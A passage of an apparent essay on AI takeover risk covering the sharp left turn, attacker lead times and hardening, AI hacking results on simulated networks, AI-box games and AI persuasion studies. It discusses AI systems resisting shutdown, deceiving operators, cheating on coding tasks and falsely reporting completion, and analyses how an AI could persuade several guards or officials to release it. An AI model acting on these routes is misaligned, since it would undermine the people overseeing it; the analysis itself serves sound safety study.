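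Combining techniques may not help much if they share weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation received the same marks on all seven conditions, and human feedback differs only in being safe from collusion between AI systems. These three are also the techniques that are inexpensive and fit easily into current training. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since only one condition is marked as defeating both, which is that systems generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways. But if a jump in capabilities defeated debate, representation engineering would have to work alone, and nobody has shown that it can do so on systems far more capable than people.

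Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They chose a sample of techniques and conditions, and further inconsistencies between their marks and their text make exact counts unreliable. For instance, they mark iterated amplification as having no problems with deception and collusion, but warn in the text that it may be prone to both.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) argues more broadly that nearly all current alignment methods will break when AI becomes sufficiently general. He predicts that some AI will become skilled enough in fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, to threaten the whole world almost on its own. He expects its capabilities to carry over to these fields while its good behaviour does not. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

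His reason is that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic underlies them all, but nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers want. Staying in operation is also useful for almost any goal, so as a system becomes more capable, it has more reason to override any training that taught it to accept shutdown. Soares imagines a developer who trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games. The training works well in the games, but after the turn the AI starts to resist shutdown and deceives its operators when that helps.

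He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors desires for food and sex because those desires helped them reproduce. When their descendants became able to understand reproduction and reshape the world, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their overriding goal.

Soares says that an AI could take the sharp left turn without improving itself, simply by becoming general enough to be dangerous, so the turn could also happen in a slow takeoff. If alignment broke at that point in both fast and slow takeoffs, its failure rate would be high and would vary little with speed. Alignment and societal hardening could still fail together, because the leap in generality that broke alignment would also produce an AI able to threaten the world. A forecaster who sorted worlds only by the length of takeoff would miss this common cause.

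Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between AI and human evolution. He argues that humans advanced suddenly because they began passing on far more of what they knew, while in other species most of what an animal learns dies with it. Language models already learn from accumulated human knowledge, so he sees no reason to expect an equivalent leap in AI. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, disputes his account of evolutionary history.

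Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope leaves out most of what drives discovery. Besides sharing ideas, people select the good ones and keep building on them. An AI that could do all of this might go far beyond existing knowledge and create situations that its training never covered. Byrnes doubts this would happen within a single training run. He expects the transition to take perhaps a couple of years, and he expects people to waste that time.

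Pope and another researcher, Beren Millidge, disagree with Soares and argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities. People often know what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to engineer a plague can still firmly oppose doing so. Likewise, an AI that had absorbed human preferences could apply them to powers that nobody has yet, and ask when it was unsure.

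Byrnes thinks the disagreement depends on whether the AI's motivation would survive as its ideas and options changed. It might survive if people stayed involved at every step and clarified their wishes as new possibilities arose, though this doesn't reassure him. Takeoff speed does matter here, because people can't give considered answers to a system that makes a year's worth of discoveries in a week.

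A commenter under Soares's post argues that accurate reasoning and the coherent pursuit of goals need not appear at the same time, even if they have a common logical basis. By analogy, matter and energy are equivalent, but learning to harness vast amounts of energy did not enable people to make matter in bulk. If superhuman scientific ability came before the coherent pursuit of goals, developers might have time to use it on alignment.

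The evidence so far does not settle the dispute. Soares expects systems to keep improving on alignment tests before the turn, which would create a false sense of security, so the improvements Chen and colleagues measured are compatible with his view. He admits this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now may continue to doubt him until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that he might also reconsider if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a turn.

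### Warnings and racing

Extra time helps only if people act on what they see. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that developers could agree to slow down once tests revealed dangerous capabilities, and that governments usually regulate in response to events. A fast takeoff might be over before developers or governments responded, while a slow one offers more chances for a frightening but survivable failure that could prompt them to act. But if Soares is right about the false sense of security, years of good test results could make developers less cautious.

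Competition can make even a clear warning ineffective. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, such as performance. They consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising on paper, but expect private companies to avoid them because a company that accepted the tax might fall behind. A delay sets a developer back further in a fast takeoff. If AI compresses a decade of progress into a year, as Situational Awareness forecasts, a developer that pauses for one month gives up ten months of progress at the old rate.

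A fast takeoff could also weaken competition. A slow takeoff gives more companies and countries time to build powerful systems, and all of them would have to agree to any pause. If a fast takeoff put one developer far ahead, that developer could stop to check its work without being overtaken, provided it knew about its lead and wanted to use it that way. Racing is therefore a less reliable reason than the shortage of time to expect alignment to fail in a fast takeoff.

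### An easier starting point

The strongest reason to doubt that alignment would be hard in a fast takeoff is that the takeoff might start from systems that are unusually easy to align. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, has compared language models with the AI that researchers once expected, which was agents trained from scratch in games and rewarded for surviving or winning. Such agents would have known little about human values, and developers would have had to teach them both what people want and how people think. Language models learn a great deal about human preferences from text. Before further training they are not agents pursuing goals of their own, and Leike considers their objectives quite easy to change.

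On this view, a fast takeoff could begin with cooperative AI researchers and safety methods that already work reasonably well. Alignment might then fail less often than in a slow takeoff that began from game-playing agents. A takeoff that came soon would also be more likely to start from language models, because developers would have had less time to replace them.

But a model can identify what people want without acting on it, and current models sometimes misbehave under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. Further training can also do unexpected damage. Dung and Mai discuss experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in many unrelated areas.

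The advantage also depends on what makes the takeoff fast. If automated researchers mainly run more and better experiments on the same sort of model, developers can still use much of what they have learned about aligning it. If the researchers invent a new way for AI to learn, that experience may be of little use. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and alignment fails 30% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. The average is 60%, as in the fast world of the earlier example, but developers who knew which case they were in could estimate their chance of failure much more accurately than those who knew only that takeoff was fast.

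## Is hardening useless against an AI with a decisive strategic advantage?

Hardening is useless against an AI that already has a decisive strategic advantage, because such an AI can by definition overcome all opposition combined, including society's defences. But the definition doesn't specify how large a lead the AI needs to gain that advantage, and hardening can affect this. An AI that could defeat a country with unpatched software and a single supplier of military robots might not be able to defeat the same country if it were better prepared.

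Hardening is therefore useless only if it barely raises the lead an attacker needs, or if attackers will be so far ahead that the increase makes no difference.

### Raising the lead an attacker needs

How useful hardening is depends heavily on the likely size of the AI's lead, as an invented example shows. Suppose takeoff is fast and a misaligned AI can take over whenever it is at least three months ahead of the best AI working for the defenders. The table gives two guesses about how far ahead it will be.

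| Lead of the misaligned AI | Close race | Runaway leader |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 5% | 5% |
| 3 to 6 months | 15% | 1% |
| Over 6 months | 80% | 94% |

Hardening fails 95% of the time in both columns, as in the fast world of the earlier two-world example. Suppose better defences raise the lead an attacker needs to six months. Hardening then fails 80% of the time in the close race and 94% of the time against the runaway leader. If alignment fails 60% of the time, the chance of takeover falls from 57% to 48% in the close race, but only to 56.4% against the runaway leader.

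Extra hardening increases the lead an attacker needs to succeed, so it changes the outcome only when the attacker's actual lead falls between the old requirement and the new one. To estimate how often that happens, a forecaster needs evidence about likely leads and about how long each side would take to turn better AI into weapons or defences.

### What a lead in months means

A six-month lead means that the runner-up will need six months to do what the leader can do today. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the best downloadable models performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Leads among the top companies can be shorter. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that three rival companies had released models within three months of each other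 that had all begun to make progress on the same difficult reasoning benchmark.

If a takeoff sped up research tenfold, as Situational Awareness forecasts, a six-month lead would be worth five years of research at the old rate. Construction might speed up much less, because someone still has to make the steel, pour the concrete and ship the parts. This would affect both attackers and defenders.

Suppose that a misaligned AI needs *A* months to build the factories, robots and weapons for a takeover. The defenders reach the same level of AI *L* months later, and then need *D* months to put countermeasures in place. They are ready in time if:

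*L + D < A*

The defenders can therefore tolerate any lead shorter than *A − D*. If the attacker needs 30 months and the defenders need 18, they can tolerate any lead under 12 months. Preparations that cut the defenders' time to 12 months would raise that limit to 18 months. But if the attacker can seize existing robots and so needs only 12 months, defenders who need 18 will lose unless they start more than six months before it does.

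Hardening can shorten *D* through stockpiles and tested designs, and lengthen *A* through robots that are hard to hijack. Measures in place before the takeoff need no further time. The inequality covers only timing, so countermeasures that are ready in time might still fail.

### The exchange over *AI 2027*

In July 2025 Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's response on the discussion site LessWrong, where he and several others debated it. Buterin set aside whether AI would progress so fast. He objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike economic and destructive powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they were. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, Buterin argued, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with his proposed defences by then.

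Kokotajlo saw no contradiction. He imagined that the new technologies would arrive, but that by then the leading companies would have absorbed or crushed their competitors. Almost all the AIs inventing them would then be working towards the same misaligned goals.

Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with an aligned AI could foil any particular method of attack and deploy the countermeasures quickly. But he thought a six-month lead was probably too large for the rival to overcome, because the stronger AI might find a strategy the defenders had not considered or sabotage their work. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the takeoff. At least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra alignment work to set a company back by more than three months.

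If this safety tax is as large as he expects, it links failures of alignment and hardening in a second way, apart from haste. The harder alignment is, the longer a misaligned rival's lead over the defenders will be.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, replied that a six-month delay seemed tolerable because an attacker also faces "multi year delays" in building physical infrastructure. The timeline of *AI 2027* gives him some support. In that scenario, the leading company decides in late 2027 that its AIs are aligned, and the attack comes about two and a half years later, in mid-2030, so a rival six months behind would have about two years to prepare. But the scenario is fictional, and neither Davidson nor Kokotajlo offers measurements of how long construction would take.

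Davidson and Kokotajlo are also partly discussing different gaps. Davidson is thinking about construction, where six months is a small part of a project lasting years. Kokotajlo is worried about a contest of ideas, in which six months of takeoff might bring as much progress as years of ordinary research. If defenders have prepared for the wrong attack, extra time to build will not help them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for more than two decades, doubted that defenders would build all the defences they could. He noted that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences for the next disaster. The defenders' time *D* therefore has to include the time they take to decide, which better AI might not shorten.

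The disagreement over concentration of power may matter more than the one over six months. What matters is how far the attacker is ahead of the most capable AI that would defend humanity. If mergers have left no independent rival, or if every rival is misaligned too, no defender will catch up. Davidson sees this as a reason to oppose merging AI development into one project. Kokotajlo agrees that it is dangerous to assume one dominant AI is the only way forward, but he wants countries to govern AI development together.

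### Surviving a strike and winning the war

Kokotajlo doubts that measures like Buterin's could stop the attacker from winning a longer war, even if they prevented it from winning in a single blow. France's power grid and networks might withstand superintelligent hacking, for example, but France would then have to defeat a huge force of robots and drones that the attacker had built in the United States and China, which have by far the world's largest economies.

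A head start matters more in such a war if industry is growing quickly. Suppose two sides start with the same number of robots, but one starts six months earlier. If each side's numbers double every year, the leader has 1.4 times as many robots as its opponent at any given time. If they double every six months, it has twice as many, and if they double every month, it has 64 times as many. The same head start would therefore lead to very different wars under Davidson's long building times and Kokotajlo's rapid industrial growth. An attacker that controlled most of the world's factories from the beginning would also have an advantage, even without a head start.

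Buterin's answer is to prevent one AI from commanding all those forces. His defences depend on local authorities running physical security, so that no single AI can control it everywhere. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that police forces could stand up to a national army of robots. He suggested dividing the army itself, with different companies supplying the AI for different units. All those AIs could still be misaligned and work together.

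Kokotajlo thinks the United States could build up its military in a way that was safe even if all the leading company's AIs were misaligned. He expects that it won't, because the precautions would slow it down in competing with China and because, in the scenario, its leaders have already decided that the AIs are trustworthy. The AIs would also be skilled at lobbying against such precautions. This prediction is about political choices, and it would be less likely to come true if the government bought from several suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons.

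Surviving the first strike might help the defenders even if they had no prospect of victory. It could give other countries time to cut off the attacker's electricity or retake its factories. But these measures would do little harm to an attacker that had already replaced human workers and soldiers with robots, so the value of surviving depends largely on how early the attacker has to strike.

### Why good AIs might lose without being behind

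A short lead does not guarantee safety. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that in many scenarios, powerful, well-behaved AIs would fail to protect the world from dangerous ones. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.) Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and the good AIs may lack resources. In the inequality, *D* may be longer than *A*, so the attacker wins even when *L* is zero.

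Byrnes thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and societal resilience are unlikely to solve these problems. The measures he thinks might be adequate are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, relying on friendly AIs that would not accept human correction, or, after an AI catastrophe, building a vast system of defence against all AGIs. He thinks people are unlikely to carry them out. His argument seriously challenges hardening as a complete solution, but it does not show that hardening has no marginal effect.

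Barten and Martin (2025) point out in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that the law also makes defence harder for aligned AIs. An aligned AI acts for people or organisations that can be sued or prosecuted, while a misaligned AI can steal money, copy itself onto other people's servers and blackmail officials. An AI run by a private security company might have few legal powers outside its clients' own systems. A police AI could pursue criminals more widely, but only within its country and only once someone had broken the law, so it would have no grounds to stop an AI that gained power legally. An army's AI could act abroad, but at the risk of starting a war.

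Legal status also gives the defenders money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of governments. New laws could allow defensive AIs to do more, though Barten and Martin warn that such laws might be dangerous or difficult to pass. Preparing rules in advance could reduce some of the defenders' disadvantage. For example, a law could specify which agency may disconnect a suspicious AI from the network, and on what evidence, so that nobody has to decide this during an attack.

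Barten and Martin's other main point, which they call the "single domain theorem", is that the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in one domain, such as biology or hacking, and victory there is enough for takeover. They judge that attackers already have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cybersecurity, while the balance in physical defence depends on the context. They call these estimates speculative.

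The theorem is true almost by definition, and its practical importance depends on how many domains are sufficient for victory on their own. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of winning in each of five domains. It succeeds 41% of the time if winning in any one is enough, but only 0.1% of the time if it has to win in three particular domains. The second figure would be higher in practice, because an AI clever enough to win in one domain would probably do well in the others. Still, a defender gains a great deal by ensuring that no single victory is enough, for instance by keeping power station controls off the network.

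Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's article, argued that defences of this kind would not hold against an AI that could innovate and plan at a truly superhuman level. He called them a stopgap that provides "months to years of improved safety". That is a substantial concession, because Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about a lead of six months. A defence that delays the attacker by a year could allow an aligned rival six months behind to catch up. Without such a rival, the year helps only if people discover the danger in that time and can still act on it.

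### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could drive humanity extinct. Its findings bear on how much physical power an attacker would need. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their starting hypothesis, that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill every human being, and set aside whether it would try.

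They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

| Method | What stands in the way | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Launching all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads | People are too dispersed, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs | No plausible route to extinction |
| Releasing engineered pathogens | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, many in communities that had isolated themselves | Not shown to be likely, but impossible to rule out |
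| Releasing very potent greenhouse gases | Someone would have to make a few hundred million tonnes without being stopped | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Manufacturers can already produce the gases on an industrial scale, and the quantity required is smaller than the mass of plastic people make each year. An attacker might also combine methods. The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), notes that a pathogen might not need to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres.

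The RAND researchers concluded that an AI would need to meet all four of these conditions to cause human extinction: have extinction as its objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without human maintainers.

The study's threshold is extinction, which is too strict a test for takeover. A nuclear war that left hundreds of millions alive could still end human control of the future, and an AI could rule permanently without killing anyone. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* also objects that an AI with secure control could take as long as it liked to reach isolated survivors, so it would not need to kill everyone in one quick attack. (Barten and Martin's article comes from the same organisation.)

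An AI's need to keep running is more relevant, because it applies to any AI that takes power by force. The RAND report notes that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that attacked before it had robots to run power stations and repair data centres might destroy itself. This supports Davidson's view that the attacker also faces long delays.

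Those delays would shrink if the AI could take over existing machines. In a paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". RAND adds that existing good practice for software-controlled machines could reduce the danger if companies applied it properly. Securing robots' update systems is therefore especially useful hardening, since it could force the attacker to build its own machines. This protection depends on cybersecurity, which is also the area with the most direct evidence about what AI attackers can do.

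### What AI attackers did to simulated networks

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In one of them, "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the model finished the range in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten.

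Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with three separate groups of Windows systems, encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its computers. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted attack route. The models had to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the research systems' main administrator account.

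AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

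Zero Energy was still easier than many real targets in important ways. No human or AI security team was watching for or responding to intruders. A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, and a standard Windows password defence was switched off. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards against hacking. The National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

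Other features made the test harder than reality. ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports the Centre's view that the simulated network was probably more secure than many real company networks. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since the models might do better with a larger budget or human help. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders. The current results show that a leading AI can overcome good passive protection in a simulated office network, but they don't show whether it can defeat people and AIs who are actively defending the network.

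The results also support Kokotajlo's view that an AI six months ahead might succeed where its rivals fail, at least in hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which sometimes defeated an undefended network, on 7 April 2026. Less than six months later, by 28 September, AISI had published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which has since defeated a much stronger network in every completed attempt.

In hacking, the attacker's time *A* may be only hours. Defenders can also move faster here than in construction, and the National Cyber Security Centre now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But defenders first have to know about the flaws. Buterin expects them to win eventually, because developers will use AI to find the flaws in their code before releasing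 it. He concedes that the attacker will find many flaws while it alone has the best tool. A six-month lead could give the attacker that advantage for six months, and for longer against systems that nobody updates.

The range measures one narrow skill, taking control of a company's computers. To take over the world, an attacker would also have to turn that access into lasting physical power. Hacking is most dangerous when it lets the attacker gain that power quickly, by taking over robots, weapons or factories that other people have built and connected to a network.

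### How large a lead makes hardening useless

Hardening probably has some use if the attacker is less than about three months ahead of an aligned rival. Even Kokotajlo is more hopeful in that case. The attacker would have little time to build up its forces before the defenders had similar AI, and countermeasures prepared in advance could decide the outcome. Defence might still fail for the reasons Byrnes gives, but better preparation would improve its chances.

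Whether hardening is useless is uncertain for leads between about six months and two years. It would be useless if the attacker could seize enough existing machines or found a method of attack that the defenders had not imagined, and the speed of recent progress in hacking makes this hard to dismiss. But the physical obstacles that RAND identified make it realistic that the attacker would have to spend several years building and could not hide what it was doing, in which case hardening would be useful. Because the lead an attacker needs could lie anywhere in this range, measures that raised that lead by a few months might prevent a takeover.

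The claim that hardening is useless is close to correct if the attacker's lead over its nearest rival is more than about two and a half years, which is how long the attacker waits in *AI 2027*. The attacker could finish building before the rival had comparable AI, and defences installed before the takeoff would have to withstand a war against a far larger robot industry. The claim is also close to correct, whatever the lead, if one misaligned AI already controls most armies and factories. These boundaries are rough judgements because nobody has measured the building times they depend on, and faster construction would lower them all.

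Barten and Martin argue that a misaligned AI might attack before it gains a decisive strategic advantage, either because it expects its developers to shut it down or because it overestimates its own strength. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who reasons that a model facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. Frequent replacement could therefore force a misaligned AI to either give up or attack while its lead is still small enough for hardening to defeat the attack.

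## Does superhuman persuasion defeat defences that depend on people?

An AI whose lead is too small to win by force might still talk people into giving it power. Persuasion could weaken both alignment and hardening, because both depend on human judgement. Developers have to recognise that a system is misaligned and stop using it, officials have to pay for defences, and guards have to refuse requests they shouldn't grant. An AI that could win the trust of all these people could defeat both defences with the same skill, which would make them more likely to fail together.

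In the *AI 2027* scenario, the misaligned AIs keep running because people wrongly trust them. In his response to the scenario, Buterin says the defences he proposes would fail if an AI controlled information so completely that nobody wanted to build them.

AI can already out-argue skilled humans in typed conversations about politics and charity. Nobody has shown that it could persuade a determined guard to open a gate. But the methods that make it persuasive seem to work on most people, which is a problem for any defence that relies on several people resisting independently.

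### The AI-box games

The best-known demonstration of the danger is a series of informal games that began in 2002. People often suggested keeping a powerful AI in a "box", meaning sealed hardware from which it could only exchange text with its programmers. Yudkowsky replied that a superhuman AI would persuade someone to let it out. To support this, he played the AI in private text chats lasting at least two hours, each against a "gatekeeper" who could not imagine giving in. The gatekeepers in the first two games both let him out, even though he had offered to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they held out.

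Yudkowsky then wrote rules for future games. The AI player may not offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until time runs out and cannot consult friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. Neither player may reveal what they said.

In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, which he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, bringing his total to three wins in five games. Even if these had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

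Yudkowsky chose his opponents, so the sample was not random. Other players have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. The AI player in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Players also decide whether to publish, and the secrecy rule stops anyone from judging whether the winning arguments would work on a guard with real responsibility. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

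The rules also exclude the most obvious precautions. One commenter on the frustrated player's report said that if a real AI gave him a plausible argument, he would think about it overnight and ask other smart people. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which the AI could speak secretly to each member of a committee, and any member could tell the others about it, but he left it to others to try. On the other hand, his gatekeepers faced a human for a few hours, whereas a real guard might face a far more able opponent for months. The games show that some people who feel certain they would refuse can change their minds, but not how often this would happen.

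### Several guards instead of one

Researchers at RAND have proposed relying on more than one person. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a summary of their report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that such safeguards are feasible, because even a superintelligence cannot escape the limits of computation, information theory and physics.

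They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan grows more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and switch to stronger encryption. Finally they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once. No amount of intelligence can break this encryption if they keep the pad secret.

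AIvan could still persuade Bob to read the message aloud. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", meaning routes around a security system. They argue that persuasion might not work and that attempting it could expose the AI. Defenders can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve a dangerous action, or by dividing a secret among several people.

Requiring several people to agree is appealing because the chances of persuading each one multiply. Suppose five guards must all agree before a door opens, and the AI has a 30% chance of persuading each one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five agree is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%.

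Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI has found an approach that works on anyone 95% of the time. To keep the average at 30%, the chance of persuading each guard without that approach has to be 13.75%. The chance that all five agree is then:

*0.2 × 0.95⁵ + 0.8 × 0.1375⁵ ≈ 0.15*

The risk is about 64 times as high as before, although each guard is exactly as persuadable on average.

| Who must agree | Chance the AI succeeds if guards are independent | Chance if there may be an approach that works on anyone |
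|---|---|---|
| One guard | 30% | 30% |
| Any three of five | 16% | 22% |
| All five | 0.24% | 15% |
| All ten | 0.0006% | 12% |

Extra guards help in both columns, but far more in the first. It takes four independent guards to bring the risk below 1%, but 59 if they might share a weakness. The second row matters because organisations often let some key-holders act without the others, so that one person's illness doesn't lock everybody out. Doing this loses most of the benefit of having five guards.

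If an AI could first test its arguments on members of the public, it might wait to approach the guards until it had found an argument that worked on nearly everyone. Its chance of persuading all five guards would then be 77%, and it would avoid the attempts that were likely to expose it.

### From one door to a whole society

Protecting a society is harder than protecting one door, because dangerous laboratories, weapons stores, waterworks and power stations would all need guards. Suppose there are 1,000 such sites, each with five independent guards who must all agree to let anyone in. An AI that tried every site would have a 91% chance of getting into at least one. But it would fail about 400 times, on average, before its first success, so the guards should raise the alarm well before then, provided they report suspicious requests and somebody compares the reports.

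Technical barriers cannot fully replace the guards. Keeping equipment offline did not protect Iran's uranium centrifuges from Stuxnet, a computer worm that human attackers got inside on portable drives. Testing and improving safeguards at thousands of sites might also take years, which a fast takeoff would not allow. And an AI that could already kill many people might frighten governments into surrender without persuading any guards. Even so, rules that require several people to approve an action would be useful against criminals and hostile states as well as misaligned AI, so they would be worth having whether or not takeoff is fast.

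The same rules can help the AI when the dangerous choice is to do nothing. Suppose five officials must all agree before they can shut down a system that their government already trusts. The AI has to persuade only one of them to object. With a 30% chance of persuading each, it succeeds 83% of the time if they decide independently. A shared weakness would lower that figure to 62%, because the AI would more often persuade several officials at once when it needed only one.

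Kokotajlo expects something like this inside the leading company. He thinks some employees would conclude that the AI was evil but fail to convince enough of their colleagues. Finnveden replied that a united company would have much more influence over its AIs. Kokotajlo agreed, but he was imagining a company in which the leaders trusted the AI and only a few junior employees had doubts.

If any one of the five officials could order a shutdown, the AI would have to persuade all five to leave it running, so it would be less likely to prevent a shutdown. But this rule would cause more false alarms, which a company or country in a close race might not tolerate.

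### What the experiments measured

Large experiments provide better evidence about persuasion, although none of them involved guards. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults. In each conversation, a model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The average shift was 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

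The models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person's opinions or background never added more than one point.

In the guard example, if persuasion worked mainly by exploiting personal weak spots, the AI would need to find a different one for each guard, and the guards' decisions might be close to independent. An approach that works on people in general makes it more likely that they will all give in together. But a method that moves most people by a few points is very different from one that works on anyone 95% of the time.

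*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Randomly recruited persuaders could earn a £10 bonus, while the other human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and helped choose the issues.

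| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which could easily have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

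Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. The AI also increased donations when participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence.

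The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. An organisation could apply the same limit to any AI that communicates with its guards. The guards would still face an opponent as persuasive as an elite debater, and a more capable AI might need fewer words.

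### From survey participants to guards and developers

These effects were large for a conversation of about 15 minutes, but they mostly faded. Among people who took a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations.

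Even if the effect of persuasion fades, that offers little protection when a decision is irreversible, because a guard has to give in only once. Fading matters more for defences that need years of public support, such as a programme to fit air filters. An AI opposed to the programme would have to keep persuading people, and the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

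We also can't calculate a guard's chance of opening a door from a shift in opinion. The participants were volunteers in online surveys who had nothing to lose by changing their minds except donations of up to £1. They had no duty to refuse and no colleagues to consult. They also didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, whereas a trained guard could be told to treat every message from an AI as a possible trick. Knowing more about the issue seems to help a little, as the AI's advantage over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less.

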